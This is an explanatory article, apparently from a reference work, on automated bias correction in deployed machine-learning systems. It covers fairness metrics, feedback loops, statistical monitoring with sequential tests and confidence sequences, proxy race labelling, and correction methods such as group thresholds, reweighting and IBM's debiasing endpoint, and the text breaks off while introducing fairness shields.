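# Automated bias correction in deployed machine-learning systems: fairness monitoring and feedback loops

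## What automated bias correction is and how feedback loops arise

Automated bias correction happens when a deployed machine-learning system changes its own decisions, inputs or model in response to a measured difference between groups of people, without a person approving each change. It is part of algorithmic fairness, the study of how systems for lending, hiring, advertising or policing treat protected groups. These are groups that the law or the operator protects from unfair treatment based on a shared trait, such as race or sex. Much of the field grew up around fixed datasets, where an engineer measures how a model treats each group, adjusts it and stops. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) observed in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that the vast majority of computer-science work on fairness dealt with such one-shot decisions. A deployed system keeps making decisions after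 the adjustment, and those decisions can change who applies, what the records contain and sometimes the people themselves.

### One cycle of an automated system

Suppose a lender uses a model to estimate the probability that each applicant for a small loan will repay. The system approves everyone whose estimate reaches a threshold, say 0.70. *Optimistic Feasible Search for Closed-Loop Fair Threshold Decision-Making* (2025) notes that such threshold rules are common because they are transparent and easy to audit. The system logs the application, the estimate and the decision, and for approved loans it later adds whether the borrower repaid.

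A second component, the monitor, reads the log and computes a fairness metric, a number that compares decisions or errors across groups. Some monitors process the log in batches. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that produce a new estimate after every observation. Suppose the lender approved 60 of the last 100 applicants in group A and 45 of the last 100 in group B. The gap is the difference between the groups on the chosen metric, here 15 percentage points.

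The controller turns that reading into a correction. It might lower the threshold for group B where the law allows a lender to use group membership. It might also reweight the data for the next round of training or overturn some individual decisions. The controller's gain is how strongly it reacts to a gap of a given size. A controller that lowers group B's threshold by 0.002 for each point of gap would move it from 0.70 to 0.67. The system then applies the new threshold to the next applicants, the monitor measures the gap in those decisions, and the cycle repeats.

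### What counts as a gap

The same 200 decisions can show a large gap on one metric and none on another. Suppose the lender knew that 70 applicants in group A and 60 in group B would repay if given a loan. It approved 60 people in group A, of whom 56 would repay, and 45 in group B, of whom 42 would.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap | Ratio (B to A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, among all applicants | 60 of 100 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 15 points | 0.75 |
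| Approved, among those who would repay | 56 of 70 (80%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 10 points | 0.88 |
| Would repay, among those approved | 56 of 60 (93%) | 42 of 45 (93%) | 0 points | 1.00 |

Demographic parity, in the first row, requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Equal opportunity, in the second row, requires those rates to be equal only among people who merit a favourable decision. Equal opportunity is harder to monitor because the lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

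Calibration concerns the scores behind the decisions. Under the definition in a Carnegie Mellon University lecture, everyone with the same score should have the same actual probability of the outcome, whatever their group. For example, if the model gives two applicants 0.8, each should have an 80% chance of repaying. The third row of the table shows a related but coarser measure that covers only the people above the threshold.

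An operator cannot in general satisfy all of these at once. Chouldechova and Roth cite proofs that, outside trivial cases, no system can equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and the share of correct approvals across groups simultaneously. Suppose the lender's controller aims at demographic parity and approves 15 more people from group B, ten of whom would repay. Both groups now have 60 approvals, which closes the gap the operator chose to correct. But the lender now approves 87% of the good borrowers in group B against 80% in group A, so the gap in equal opportunity has reversed to favour group B. A new gap has also opened in the share of approved borrowers who would repay, which has fallen to 87% in group B while staying at 93% in group A.

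It could also have reached demographic parity by rejecting 15 more people from group A. This is levelling down, in which the gap closes because the better-off group does worse, while nobody in the other group gains. A gap of zero on the monitor can therefore reflect quite different outcomes for the people concerned. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) warns of levelling down in systems that make step-by-step decisions about students. In the paper's simulations, a controller with a built-in floor avoided a final loss in either group's average knowledge, but the paper offers no guarantee for individual students or for a deployed tutor.

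### The correction loop and the data loop

A correction loop is the cycle of measuring a gap, correcting for it and measuring again. People design it to shrink the gap. The system's decisions also form a data loop, because they shape the data that the system or its monitor later learns from. For example, police patrols produce the arrest records that a policing model may later train on. A data loop is usually unintended, and it may shrink or widen the gap. In a runaway loop, a small initial difference grows instead of fading.

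Engineers call a feedback loop negative when it dampens a disturbance and positive when it amplifies one, whether the results are good or bad. A thermostat uses negative feedback, as does a correction loop that works as intended, while a runaway loop is positive feedback. Everyday usage often reverses these terms. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, found that a survey of fairness research used "negative" for a loop that engineers would call positive, in which prison reduces people's access to finance and so increases reoffending.

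Fybish and Susnjak (2026) distinguish self-fulfilling loops from self-negating ones in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, using two hospital examples. In the self-fulfilling loop, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, so doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. In the self-negating loop, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, so staff may arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The second prediction was useful, but the records make it look wrong.

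### Five places where a decision can feed back

"Data loop" covers several mechanisms, and a correction that works on one may have no effect on another. Pagan and colleagues sort them by the part of the system that a decision changes. They treat the system as a chain in which a person enters the pool, has certain real characteristics, shows measurable signs of them, receives a prediction and a decision, and later produces an outcome that may become training data.

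| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters or stays in the pool | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | A news feed shifts its reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The recorded characteristics | A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default |
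| Outcome | The result the model tries to predict | A high interest rate makes default more likely |
| Model | Which cases join the training data | A hiring model learns only about the candidates the firm hired |

Some of these loops can also be adversarial, meaning that people respond strategically to the decision rule. In an adversarial feature loop, for example, an applicant may open several credit lines to look more creditworthy without becoming more likely to repay. A student who studies harder to meet a college's published criteria and becomes better prepared is part of an adversarial individual loop, so "adversarial" need not imply bad faith. The published version of the classification, reprinted in Baumann's *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), adds an adversarial model loop, in which a group of people coordinate changes to their own data, knowing it will be used for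 training. That version also tests the classification on 27 papers, and every case in them fits. The categories can overlap, though, and a single lending system may contain all five.

To see what effect such loops have, Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends one item to 1,000 users in two groups. In the version with a sampling loop, the groups began almost equal, at 496 and 504, but the second was less interested in the item on average. Users who received no recommendation left, and the simulation drew each replacement from the two groups in proportion to their current shares. After 10,000 steps the second group had shrunk to 89 members, and the numbers then held steady. Neither group was under-represented at the start, so the loop itself produced the imbalance.

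The feature version had the opposite result. Both groups were equally interested, but the system initially underestimated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation produced a new, accurate observation, and after 50,000 steps the error had nearly disappeared. Both results follow from rules that the researchers wrote, so they show what a data loop can do but give little evidence of how often this happens on real platforms.

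The sampling loop makes bias harder to monitor. When the people a system serves worst stop using it, their cases drop out of the log. The gap among the remaining users may then narrow, and a controller that uses only live decisions would reduce its correction just as the harm became permanent.

### How the two loops combine

A simple calculation shows why the outcome depends on both loops together. Suppose that in each round the data loop adds a fraction *a* of the current gap, and the controller removes a fraction *k* of it. Then

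next gap = (1 + *a* − *k*) × current gap.

If the lender's gap starts at 15 points and *a* is 0.2, then without a controller the gap grows to 18 points after one round and 21.6 after two. A controller with *k* = 0.5 reduces it to 10.5 and then to about 7.4. With *k* = 0.1, the controller corrects in the right direction every round, but the gap still grows to 16.5 and then to about 18.2. An operator who looked only at the controller's log would see sensible corrections and could miss that the gap was growing.

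Too strong a correction can widen the gap. With *k* = 2.5, the gap swings to 19.5 points in favour of the other group, then to about 25 points in the original direction, and each later swing is wider. In this model, the gap shrinks towards zero only if *k* is between *a* and 2 + *a*.

Limits in real systems can halt a positive feedback loop. An approval rate, for instance, cannot rise above 100%. Pagan and colleagues point out that positive feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems, such as the formula above, and that negative feedback does not guarantee stability even in those. They prefer to ask whether the whole system settles and whether the state it settles in is acceptable. A system can be stable in an unacceptable state, as the simulated platform was with 89 members of the second group remaining.

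The formula also assumes that the correction doesn't change *a*, which is probably its least realistic feature. Lowering a threshold brings in new borrowers. If they repay, their credit scores rise and the data loop begins to help. If many default, their scores fall and the gap between the groups widens. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) treats it as well known that requiring equal selection rates, either overall or among the qualified, can worsen the disparity between groups. It instead limits the difference between the groups' average scores after the decisions take effect.

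De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, argue that a one-time correction may fail because the feedback loop keeps running and can bring the disparity back. This is the best argument for continuous correction, but it assumes that the monitor can predict how the system will behave. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, model decisions as a series of coin tosses and prove that no monitor can reliably estimate the long-run average without some assumption about how the coins change. A process that has produced only tails so far may produce only heads after the next toss, with no warning in the record. A monitor can therefore measure the disparity so far, but it needs a model of the feedback loop to forecast it.

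### Degrees of automation

Systems differ in how much they may do once the monitor finds a gap. Some only raise an alert. Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a commercial monitoring service, recomputes bias metrics on each scheduled window of live data and alerts the operator when a window's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). The open-source toolkits AIF360 and Fairlearn do less, because they evaluate a model at a single point in time. Other systems calculate a correction, such as a new threshold, and wait for a person to approve it. Neither raising an alert nor proposing a correction is automated bias correction in the strict sense, because a person still decides on each change.

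The third degree is correction within fixed limits. The lender's controller might be allowed to move a threshold by up to 0.05 but have to refer any larger change to a person. Cano and colleagues describe the formal counterpart, an enforcer, which monitors decisions and can override them to keep a metric within a target range. Their simplest enforcer, for a series of coin tosses, checks the running average before each toss, then forces heads if the average is at or below the target and tails if it is above. They prove that this keeps the average in range, but the coin no longer affects the result. Applied to loans, the same rule would hit its target without regard to anyone's application, so the limits have to cover how far the controller may intervene as well as how large a gap it may tolerate.

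At the fourth degree, the system corrects and retrains itself without required human review. Its corrections change decisions, which change the training data, and the model retrained on that data changes the next decisions. The data loop can also occur at the lower degrees, but these leave a person an opportunity to notice it. For example, a lender that only receives alerts may still retrain its model every month on the loans it approved.

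How much automation is reasonable depends on what the system is used to decide. Fybish and Susnjak rate systems by how strongly their predictions change the data and how serious the consequences are. They accept automatic retraining for personal music recommendations, where the effects are small and private. For credit scoring and bail decisions, they put governance before automation, partly because a model retrained until it stops changing may end up unfair. They call each system's rating a subjective judgement, and the operator has to make it before switching on the controller.

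## Measuring a disparity on live decisions

Before a monitor can report a gap, its operator has to choose a fairness metric, the groups to compare, a baseline, a time window and a rule for raising an alarm. There is no standard method for making these choices, even in lending, where US regulators examine firms for discrimination. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which draws on 35 interviews, found that lenders share a minimum set of anti-discrimination practices but vary widely in how they test for discrimination. The choices matter more once a controller acts on the result, because a measurement error then changes who gets a loan.

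### Which metric

The best-known dispute over metrics concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of Black and white defendants rated high risk went on to reoffend.

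Both descriptions were accurate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with one equation that holds within any group:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome. PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and FNR is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses. In the COMPAS data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV were 60% and FNR were 35% in both groups, the equation would give false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. No adjustment can equalise PPV, FNR and the false positive rate across groups while the base rates differ, unless the tool makes no errors.

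Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching result for scores. Three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal: calibration within each group, the same average score across groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score across groups for people who don't. To see why, let *x* be the average score of people who will repay and *y* the average score of people who won't, with both the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, and therefore *p* = *y* / (1 − *x* + *y*). Nothing on the right depends on the group, so the base rates must be equal. The formula breaks down only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction. Accepting small gaps helps little,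 because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

Closing one gap can therefore force a controller to open another. In the lending example, 70% of group A and 60% of group B would repay. Suppose the controller achieves equal opportunity by approving 80% of the good borrowers in each group, and that 93% of approved borrowers repay in both. By Chouldechova's equation, the lender must then be approving about 14% of the would-be defaulters in group A and 9% of those in group B. A second controller set to close that gap would have to break one of the other equalities, and the two controllers would keep reversing each other's changes. It is safer to give the controller a single target and have the monitor track the other metrics, with limits at which the controller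 stops. The choice of target does not follow from the theorem, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A data loop that changes who repays also changes the base rates, and with them the size of the conflict.

The operator must also decide whether to compare the two rates by subtracting or dividing them. Henzinger and colleagues subtract them for demographic parity and divide them for disparate impact, a related metric that should be close to 1. Ratios become unstable when a rate nears zero. Suppose the lender offers a special interest rate to 4 of 400 applicants in group A and 2 of 400 in group B. The gap is half a percentage point and the ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.5, but one more offer in group B would raise the ratio to 0.75. The 95% interval for the original ratio runs from roughly 0.09 to 2.7, and with no offers in group A the ratio would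 be undefined. If the lender instead approved 240 applicants in group A and 180 in group B, the ratio would be 0.75, with a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 0.86.

Ratios also depend on which outcome the operator counts. Approval rates of 99% and 98% have a ratio of 0.99, while the matching rejection rates of 1% and 2% differ by a factor of two. A controller that reacts to a ratio of rare events may therefore make a large correction in response to a single case. The difference between the rates is steadier, but it can make a rare harm look negligible, so the monitor should also show the raw counts.

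### Which groups, and what to do when labels are missing

Dividing people into more groups adds comparisons and leaves fewer decisions in each group. The COMPAS data recorded six racial groups, and Chouldechova analysed the two that made up 85% of the people. Six groups produce 15 pairs, and splitting each group by sex raises that to 66. Some monitors report the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. If six groups of 400 people all had a true approval rate of 50%, chance alone would produce a difference of about 6 percentage points on average.

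Operators often don't know who belongs to which group. For example, US lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race outside mortgage lending. The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from surname and address using census data. The US consumer finance regulator used it in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car-loan company. For each race, BISG multiplies the share of people with that surname who are of that race by the share of that race's population who live in that area. It then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose 60% of people with a surname are white and 40% are Black, and that 1 in 10,000 of the country's white people and 4 in 10,000 of its Black people live in the neighbourhood. The products are 0.6 and 1.6 per 10,000, so BISG gives a probability of 1.6/2.2, or 73%, that the person is Black.

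This calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) points out that this assumption fails when relatives live near each other. It also fails when a woman takes the surname of a husband of another race.

Errors in group labels can shrink the measured gap even when they are unrelated to approval. Suppose the true approval rates are 60% in group A and 50% in group B, and 85% of the people with each label belong to that group. With such errors, people labelled A have an approval rate of 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 50 = 58.5%, and people labelled B have one of 51.5%. The measured gap is therefore 7 points, while the true gap is 10. Xin and colleagues derive the general rule that each labelled group's rate is a weighted average of the true groups' rates.

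The measured gap shrinks more when one group is a small minority. Suppose group B makes up 10% of applicants and the method labels 85% of each group correctly. Out of 1,000 applicants, it labels 85 members of group B and 135 members of group A as B. Most of the people it labels B therefore belong to group A, and the true 10-point gap appears as 3.7 points.

When the monitor underestimates the gap, the controller corrects less of it. In the previous section's formula, the gap shrinks if the controller removes 25% of it each round and the data loop adds 20%. If the monitor detects only 70% of the gap, the controller removes only 17.5% each round and the gap grows.

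When label errors are related to the outcome, the reading can go wrong in either direction. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, give a hypothetical case with two neighbourhoods:

| Neighbourhood | Group A | Group B | Label given to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 people, 70% approved | 30 people, 80% approved | A |
| Low income | 30 people, 20% approved | 70 people, 30% approved | B |

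The true approval rates are 55% for group A and 45% for group B, a gap of 10 points. The labels are right for 70% of people in each group, so if the mistakes were random, the measured gap would shrink to 4 points. But the members of group B who are wrongly labelled are richer and have high approval rates, so they raise the average for "group A". The measured gap is 46 points, more than four times the true one, and a controller acting on it would overcorrect heavily.

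An alternative to labelling people is to count each person fractionally, for instance as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B. In the example above, this lowers the estimated gap to about 18 points, which is still too high. Chen and colleagues proved that this weighting is accurate in large samples if approval doesn't depend on race among people with the same surname and address. When a lender favours group A over group B among such people, weighting understates the gap.

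In *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, Argyle and Barber (2024) compared predictions from BISG, which infers race from surname and neighbourhood, with the self-reported race of Florida voters. BISG misclassified 15.1% of all voters and 33.5% of Black voters, including nearly all Black voters in the wealthiest areas. Because many Black and white Americans share surnames, BISG relies on neighbourhood to distinguish them and tends to misclassify Black residents of mostly white areas as white. A second model with more personal and neighbourhood data lowered the error rate for Black voters to 23.1% but raised it for white voters from 6.7% to 8.2%.

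*Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that BISG errors understated racial disparities in small-business loan approval by 43%. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) gives the rounded figures as 1.4 points under BISG and 2.3 points with race probabilities inferred from images of the applicants. BISG's errors also affect who benefits from a correction. Greenwald and colleagues concluded that regulating by self-identified race would increase lending to Black borrowers but shift loans towards affluent areas.

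Xin and colleagues found that inferred race labels overstated the gap in car-insurance premiums between Black and white voters in North Carolina. They took voter records with self-reported race and assigned each voter the average premium for a standard driver of the same age group and gender in the same ZIP code, rather than the price the voter actually paid. With self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Random label errors would have reduced the measured gap to $1.71, but labels inferred from first name, surname and address increased it to $3.42. Both the label errors and the premiums depended on the neighbourhood's racial make-up and income.

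Better estimators also rest on assumptions. A correction called BIRDiE assumes that a person's name is unrelated to the outcome once race and location are known, which *ℓBISG* (2026) describes as often more plausible than the assumption behind simple weighting. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) predicts that married surnames will bias BIRDiE too. Its formula for the bias multiplies how common married surnames from another race are by how much they reduce the chance of a correct label, and by how much the women who have them differ from other women of their race. Suppose 20% of a group's women have such a surname, the method labels 30% of them correctly against 80% of the others, and their approval rate is 10 percentage points higher than the others'. The estimated approval rate for the group's women would then be about 1.1 points too low.

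The best remedy is to collect self-reported race from at least a sample of customers, where the law allows it. The operator can then measure the label errors and check whether they correlate with the outcome. Without such a sample, the data may be consistent with a range of gaps, and a cautious controller would act only when the entire range lies on one side of its limit.

### Baseline and time window

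The measured disparity depends on whether the monitor compares everyone in the two groups or only people who are similar in other respects. In the North Carolina data, the Black–white difference in premiums by self-reported race fell from $2.66 to $1.74 after Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and the income, poverty and unemployment of the area. Which figure is fairer depends on whether those factors are legitimate reasons to charge more.

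Adjusting for differences between groups is especially risky inside a data loop. If past rejections have lowered group B's credit scores, a comparison of applicants with equal scores may show no gap, even though the system helped to cause the difference in scores. An operator should adjust only for factors that its own decisions don't change, or also report the unadjusted gap. The measured gap can also depend on whether the operator counts people or decisions, because one person may apply five times or see the same advertisement fifty times.

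A monitor that averages over the whole history reacts more slowly as decisions accumulate. As Cano and colleagues note, one new decision can move an average of *t* decisions by at most 1/*t*. Suppose a lender has made 10,000 decisions with no gap, and a faulty update then creates a gap of 10 points. After another 1,000 decisions, the full-history average shows a gap of only about 0.9 points. A sliding window reacts faster, but its estimate is noisier because it contains fewer cases.

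Metrics that depend on outcomes lag behind the decisions they measure. In lending, a monitor of equal opportunity has to wait until loans fall due, and even then the lender learns only whether the people it approved repaid. If the loans run for two years, today's reading describes the model of two years ago, and a controller may correct a fault that no longer exists.

### Telling a gap from noise

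Suppose the lender approves 50% of 400 applicants in group A and 45% of 400 in group B. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is √(0.50 × 0.50 / 400 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 400), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 5-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to 12 points. The data are compatible with no gap and with a gap more than twice the size of the observed one.

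With the same two rates, the interval excludes zero only once each group has about 765 decisions. Even then, the test will miss a true gap of 5 points about half the time, because half of all samples will show a smaller gap. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly 1,560 decisions per group, or almost four months for a lender with 100 applicants a week from each group.

Repeated testing makes false alarms likely. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. If the operator runs it every week on new decisions, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. False alarms waste time when a person reviews the alerts, but when a controller automatically adjusts the system in response, each one changes real decisions and may create a real gap.

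The operator could use a stricter significance level each week. Dividing the 5% by 52 keeps the chance of a false alarm over the year below 5%, but the gap above would then need about 2,170 decisions per group to be significant, nearly three times as many. This correction also covers only one year of weekly tests.

### Tests that remain valid at every look

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that the operator can check after every decision. It works like a series of bets by an imaginary sceptic who thinks the system is unfair. The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new pair of decisions, one from each group. After each pair, the test multiplies the wealth by

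1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B),

where an approval counts as 1, a rejection as 0, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.2, the wealth grows by 20% when the lender approves only the applicant from group A, shrinks by 20% when it approves only the one from group B, and otherwise stays the same. If the approval rates are equal, gains and losses are equally likely and the expected wealth never rises above 1. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20. The operator raises an alarm at 20 and has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however often anyone looks.

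If there is a gap, the wealth tends to grow exponentially. With approval rates of 60% and 45% and λ = 0.2, the wealth reaches 20 after about 150 pairs on average. With rates of 50% and 45%, this takes about 1,200 pairs even with the best fixed bet. The real test takes somewhat longer because it has to estimate the size and direction of the bet from earlier decisions. Chugg and colleagues proved that the expected waiting time grows roughly with one over the square of the gap, so a gap half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

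The method also allows a tolerance, which is more practical than requiring a gap of exactly zero. The sceptic splits the starting money between two games, one betting that group A is ahead by more than the tolerance and the other that group B is. The time to detect a gap depends on how far it exceeds the tolerance. With a 5-point tolerance, a 10-point gap takes about as long to detect as a 5-point gap would with no tolerance. The guarantee still holds if the model is retrained or the population changes, but the method may miss a gap that opens briefly and then closes.

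Chugg and colleagues compared a betting-based test with conventional tests run on successive batches of stored credit, census and health-insurance data. Batch tests that weren't corrected for repeated testing were occasionally faster, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. Corrected batch tests were usually slower than the betting test. When the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, even the corrected tests sometimes exceeded their false-alarm limit, while the betting test stayed within it. The experiments did not include a live controller. In a correction loop, the operator would have to restart the test after each change to the model, with a new 5% risk of a false alarm each time.

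A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimates. It is a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true value at the same time. An ordinary 95% interval promises this only for a single moment, and over an endless run it will almost certainly be wrong at some point. Cano and colleagues give formulas for both kinds when a group's approval rate is constant. At the 95% level they work out as follows:

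| Decisions so far | Valid at one chosen moment | Valid at every moment |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | ± 6.8 points | ± 14.6 points |
| 10,000 | ± 1.4 points | ± 3.1 points |

Continuous checking therefore roughly doubles the width of the interval, and the interval for a gap is wider still because it combines two rates. A controller needs the size of the gap as well as evidence that it exists, so a confidence sequence suits it better than an alarm alone. For instance, the controller could correct only the amount by which the lower bound on the gap's size exceeds the tolerance.

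### Runtime monitors

In software engineering, a runtime monitor is a program that observes another program while it runs. The monitors that Henzinger and colleagues tested on simulated lending and college admissions took less than a millisecond to update after each observation, so speed is not an obstacle. It is harder to establish what can be learned from a monitor's observations.

As the previous section noted, a monitor can measure the disparity so far but needs assumptions to forecast it. Cano and colleagues set out which assumptions support which conclusions. If the monitor sees every decision and the true group labels, the gap so far is a simple count with no statistical error. A controller, however, changes future decisions, so it also needs the probabilities behind them:

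| What the monitor may assume | What it can then establish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The gap in decisions already made |
| Approval rates never change | Past, current and long-run rates |
| The system moves between visible states with fixed probabilities | Current and average rates, now or a set number of steps ahead |
| The states are hidden, but the system has settled and the operator knows a limit on how long settling takes | Long-run rates |
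| Each outcome shifts the rate by a known amount | The current rate and the average rate so far |

A monitor can report a wrong result with high confidence if its assumptions are false. Cano and colleagues describe a process that switches very rarely between a coin with a 90% chance of heads and one with a 10% chance. Heads and tails are equally common in the long run, but a monitor designed for a single fixed coin will report bias after a long run of mostly heads. A lender whose applicants change with the seasons could have the same problem. For the simple data loop in the last row of the table, the monitor needs the strength of each outcome's feedback as an input, and in practice this is usually the least certain quantity.

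*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitoring tool meant to be usable without specialist training. The operator writes the fairness metric almost as it appears in a textbook and chooses whether to compute it over the full history or a sliding window. The tool then plots the values live and marks every moment when the gap exceeds a threshold. It can also pull early readings towards a preset value so that the first few cases don't cause wild swings, but this can hide a real gap while data are scarce.

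In its first test, FairMon replayed the COMPAS records and compared, across groups, how often the tool had rated defendants who reoffended within two years as high risk. It marked the points at which the difference between groups exceeded 10 percentage points. The new notation cut the instructions for this metric from 30 lines to 13. The second test used the EU's public database of content-moderation decisions by large online platforms. In December 2025, the Google Play Store consistently automated over 90% of its moderation decisions in Italian and English. The German share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. A monitor can avoid picking up this weekly cycle by using windows of whole weeks. With a two-day window, it would have reported the gap opening and closing every week, and a controller attached to it would have repeatedly adjusted the system in response.

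Both tests used real records and show that the tool can express and display such metrics. Baumeister and colleagues did not measure how often its alarms are false. The alarm compares the estimate with the threshold without allowing for the margin of error. With 100 decisions per group and a true approval rate of 50% in both, chance alone pushes the estimate past 10 points about 16% of the time. That may be tolerable for a chart that a person looks at. Before the same signal drives a controller, the operator should replace the estimate with the near end of a confidence sequence, so that the alarm sounds only when the whole interval lies beyond the threshold.

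## Choosing a correction and how strongly it acts

In the lending example, the controller could respond to the monitor's reading by moving group B's threshold, reweighting the training data, retraining the model or reversing individual decisions. A similar choice arises for controllers that reorder recommendations or, like Meta's, adjust bids in ad auctions. The options act at different points between the data and the decision, so they differ in how soon they work and what else they affect.

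### Group-specific thresholds

The simplest correction changes the cut-off for one group without changing the model. To reach demographic parity, the controller ranks group B's recent applicants by score and finds the cut-off that would have approved the same share as in group A. Group A's approval rate is 60%, so the new cut-off is the 60th-highest score among group B's last 100 applicants.

Equal opportunity requires an extra estimation step, because the lender doesn't know which rejected applicants would have repaid. Calibrated scores can replace the missing outcomes, because their sum estimates how many applicants would repay. The controller adds up the scores of all group B's applicants, then lowers the cut-off until the people above it account for 80% of that total. However, the lender has made no loans below the old cut-off, so it cannot check whether the scores in that range, which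 the correction relies on, are calibrated.

Separate thresholds treat two applicants with the same score differently because of their group. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, observes that corrections applied after training are easy to implement but tend to compromise individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. The lender must also know each applicant's group when it decides, and be allowed to use that information. However, a new threshold takes effect with the next applicant, and the operator can see exactly what changed and reverse it.

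### Reweighting and retraining

A controller can instead correct the data the model learns from. Reweighting makes some past records count for more than others. A common formula gives each combination of group and outcome a weight equal to the number of records it would have if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. For example, if 70 of 100 past borrowers in group A and 60 of 100 in group B repaid, the overall rate is 65%. Group B's repaid loans get a weight of 65/60, or 1.08, and its defaults get 35/40, or 0.88. Group A's repaid loans get 0.93 and its defaults get 1.17. The lender then retrains its model on the weighted data, in which both groups repay 65% of the time.

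The weights balance the outcomes in the training data, so the new model's decisions may still show a gap. Cano Córdoba notes that corrections to the data may not generalise well. They can also spoil calibration. If 60% of group B repay, a model trained on data corrected to show 65% will tend to overestimate the group's chance of repaying.

Another method changes the training objective, so that the model minimises its error plus a penalty for the gap. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) trained several such models in *Fairness Shields*, including one that predicts income from US census records. The penalty cut the demographic-parity gap between men and women from 16.5 points to 0.2, while accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 82.5%. But the equal-opportunity gap grew from 9.6 points to 32.8, which an operator monitoring only accuracy and demographic parity would have missed.

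Retraining is the hardest of these corrections to control. It can change decisions about people whose scores were far from the threshold, and it takes time to collect enough new outcomes. A sensible arrangement is to retrain rarely, with a person comparing the old and new models, and to use a smaller correction, such as adjusting a threshold, between retrainings.

### Changing individual decisions: IBM's endpoint

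A third approach overrides some of the results without changing the model or the threshold. IBM's *Reviewing debiased transactions*, the documentation for a commercial monitoring service, describes a version that customers can switch on.

Every hour, the service examines the records the customer's model has recently processed. It swaps the group attribute in a record, from minority to majority or the reverse, and sends the altered record back to the model. It then compares the two predictions. The service also builds a second model, which predicts whether the first is likely to be biased on a new record. IBM calls this hourly process passive debiasing. It displays what the fairness score would be with corrected outputs but doesn't change the customer's decisions.

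Active debiasing can change the model's predictions. The customer's application sends each new case to a special endpoint, an address through which programs exchange data. If the service finds that the model is biased on that case, it returns the model's answer to the altered record. Otherwise, it returns the model's own answer. For example, if the model rejects a woman but approves the same application when the record describes a man, the endpoint returns an approval along with the original rejection.

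Debiasing is off by default, but IBM recommends that production applications call the debiasing endpoint instead of the ordinary one. A customer who does so and acts on the corrected answers has automated bias correction in the strict sense. A permanent repair still requires someone to label the biased records by hand before the customer retrains the model on them.

The swap tests whether the group attribute itself alters the answer. IBM says that its service also detects indirect bias, but a model that relies on postcodes may give the same answer to both versions of a record, in which case the swap corrects nothing. The endpoint also has no adjustable gain. How many answers it corrects depends on how many flip after the swap, which may have little to do with the size of the gap between groups. IBM's documentation describes the mechanism but doesn't report how well it works.

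### Fairness shields

A fairness shield is a more selective version of the enforcer in the first section. It stands between the model and the applicant. For each case, it receives the person's group, the model's recommendation and the cost of reversing that recommendation, then makes the final decision. Cano and colleagues designed it to guarantee that the gap is within a set limit after a fixed number of decisions in every possible run, while keeping the expected cost of the reversals as low as possible.

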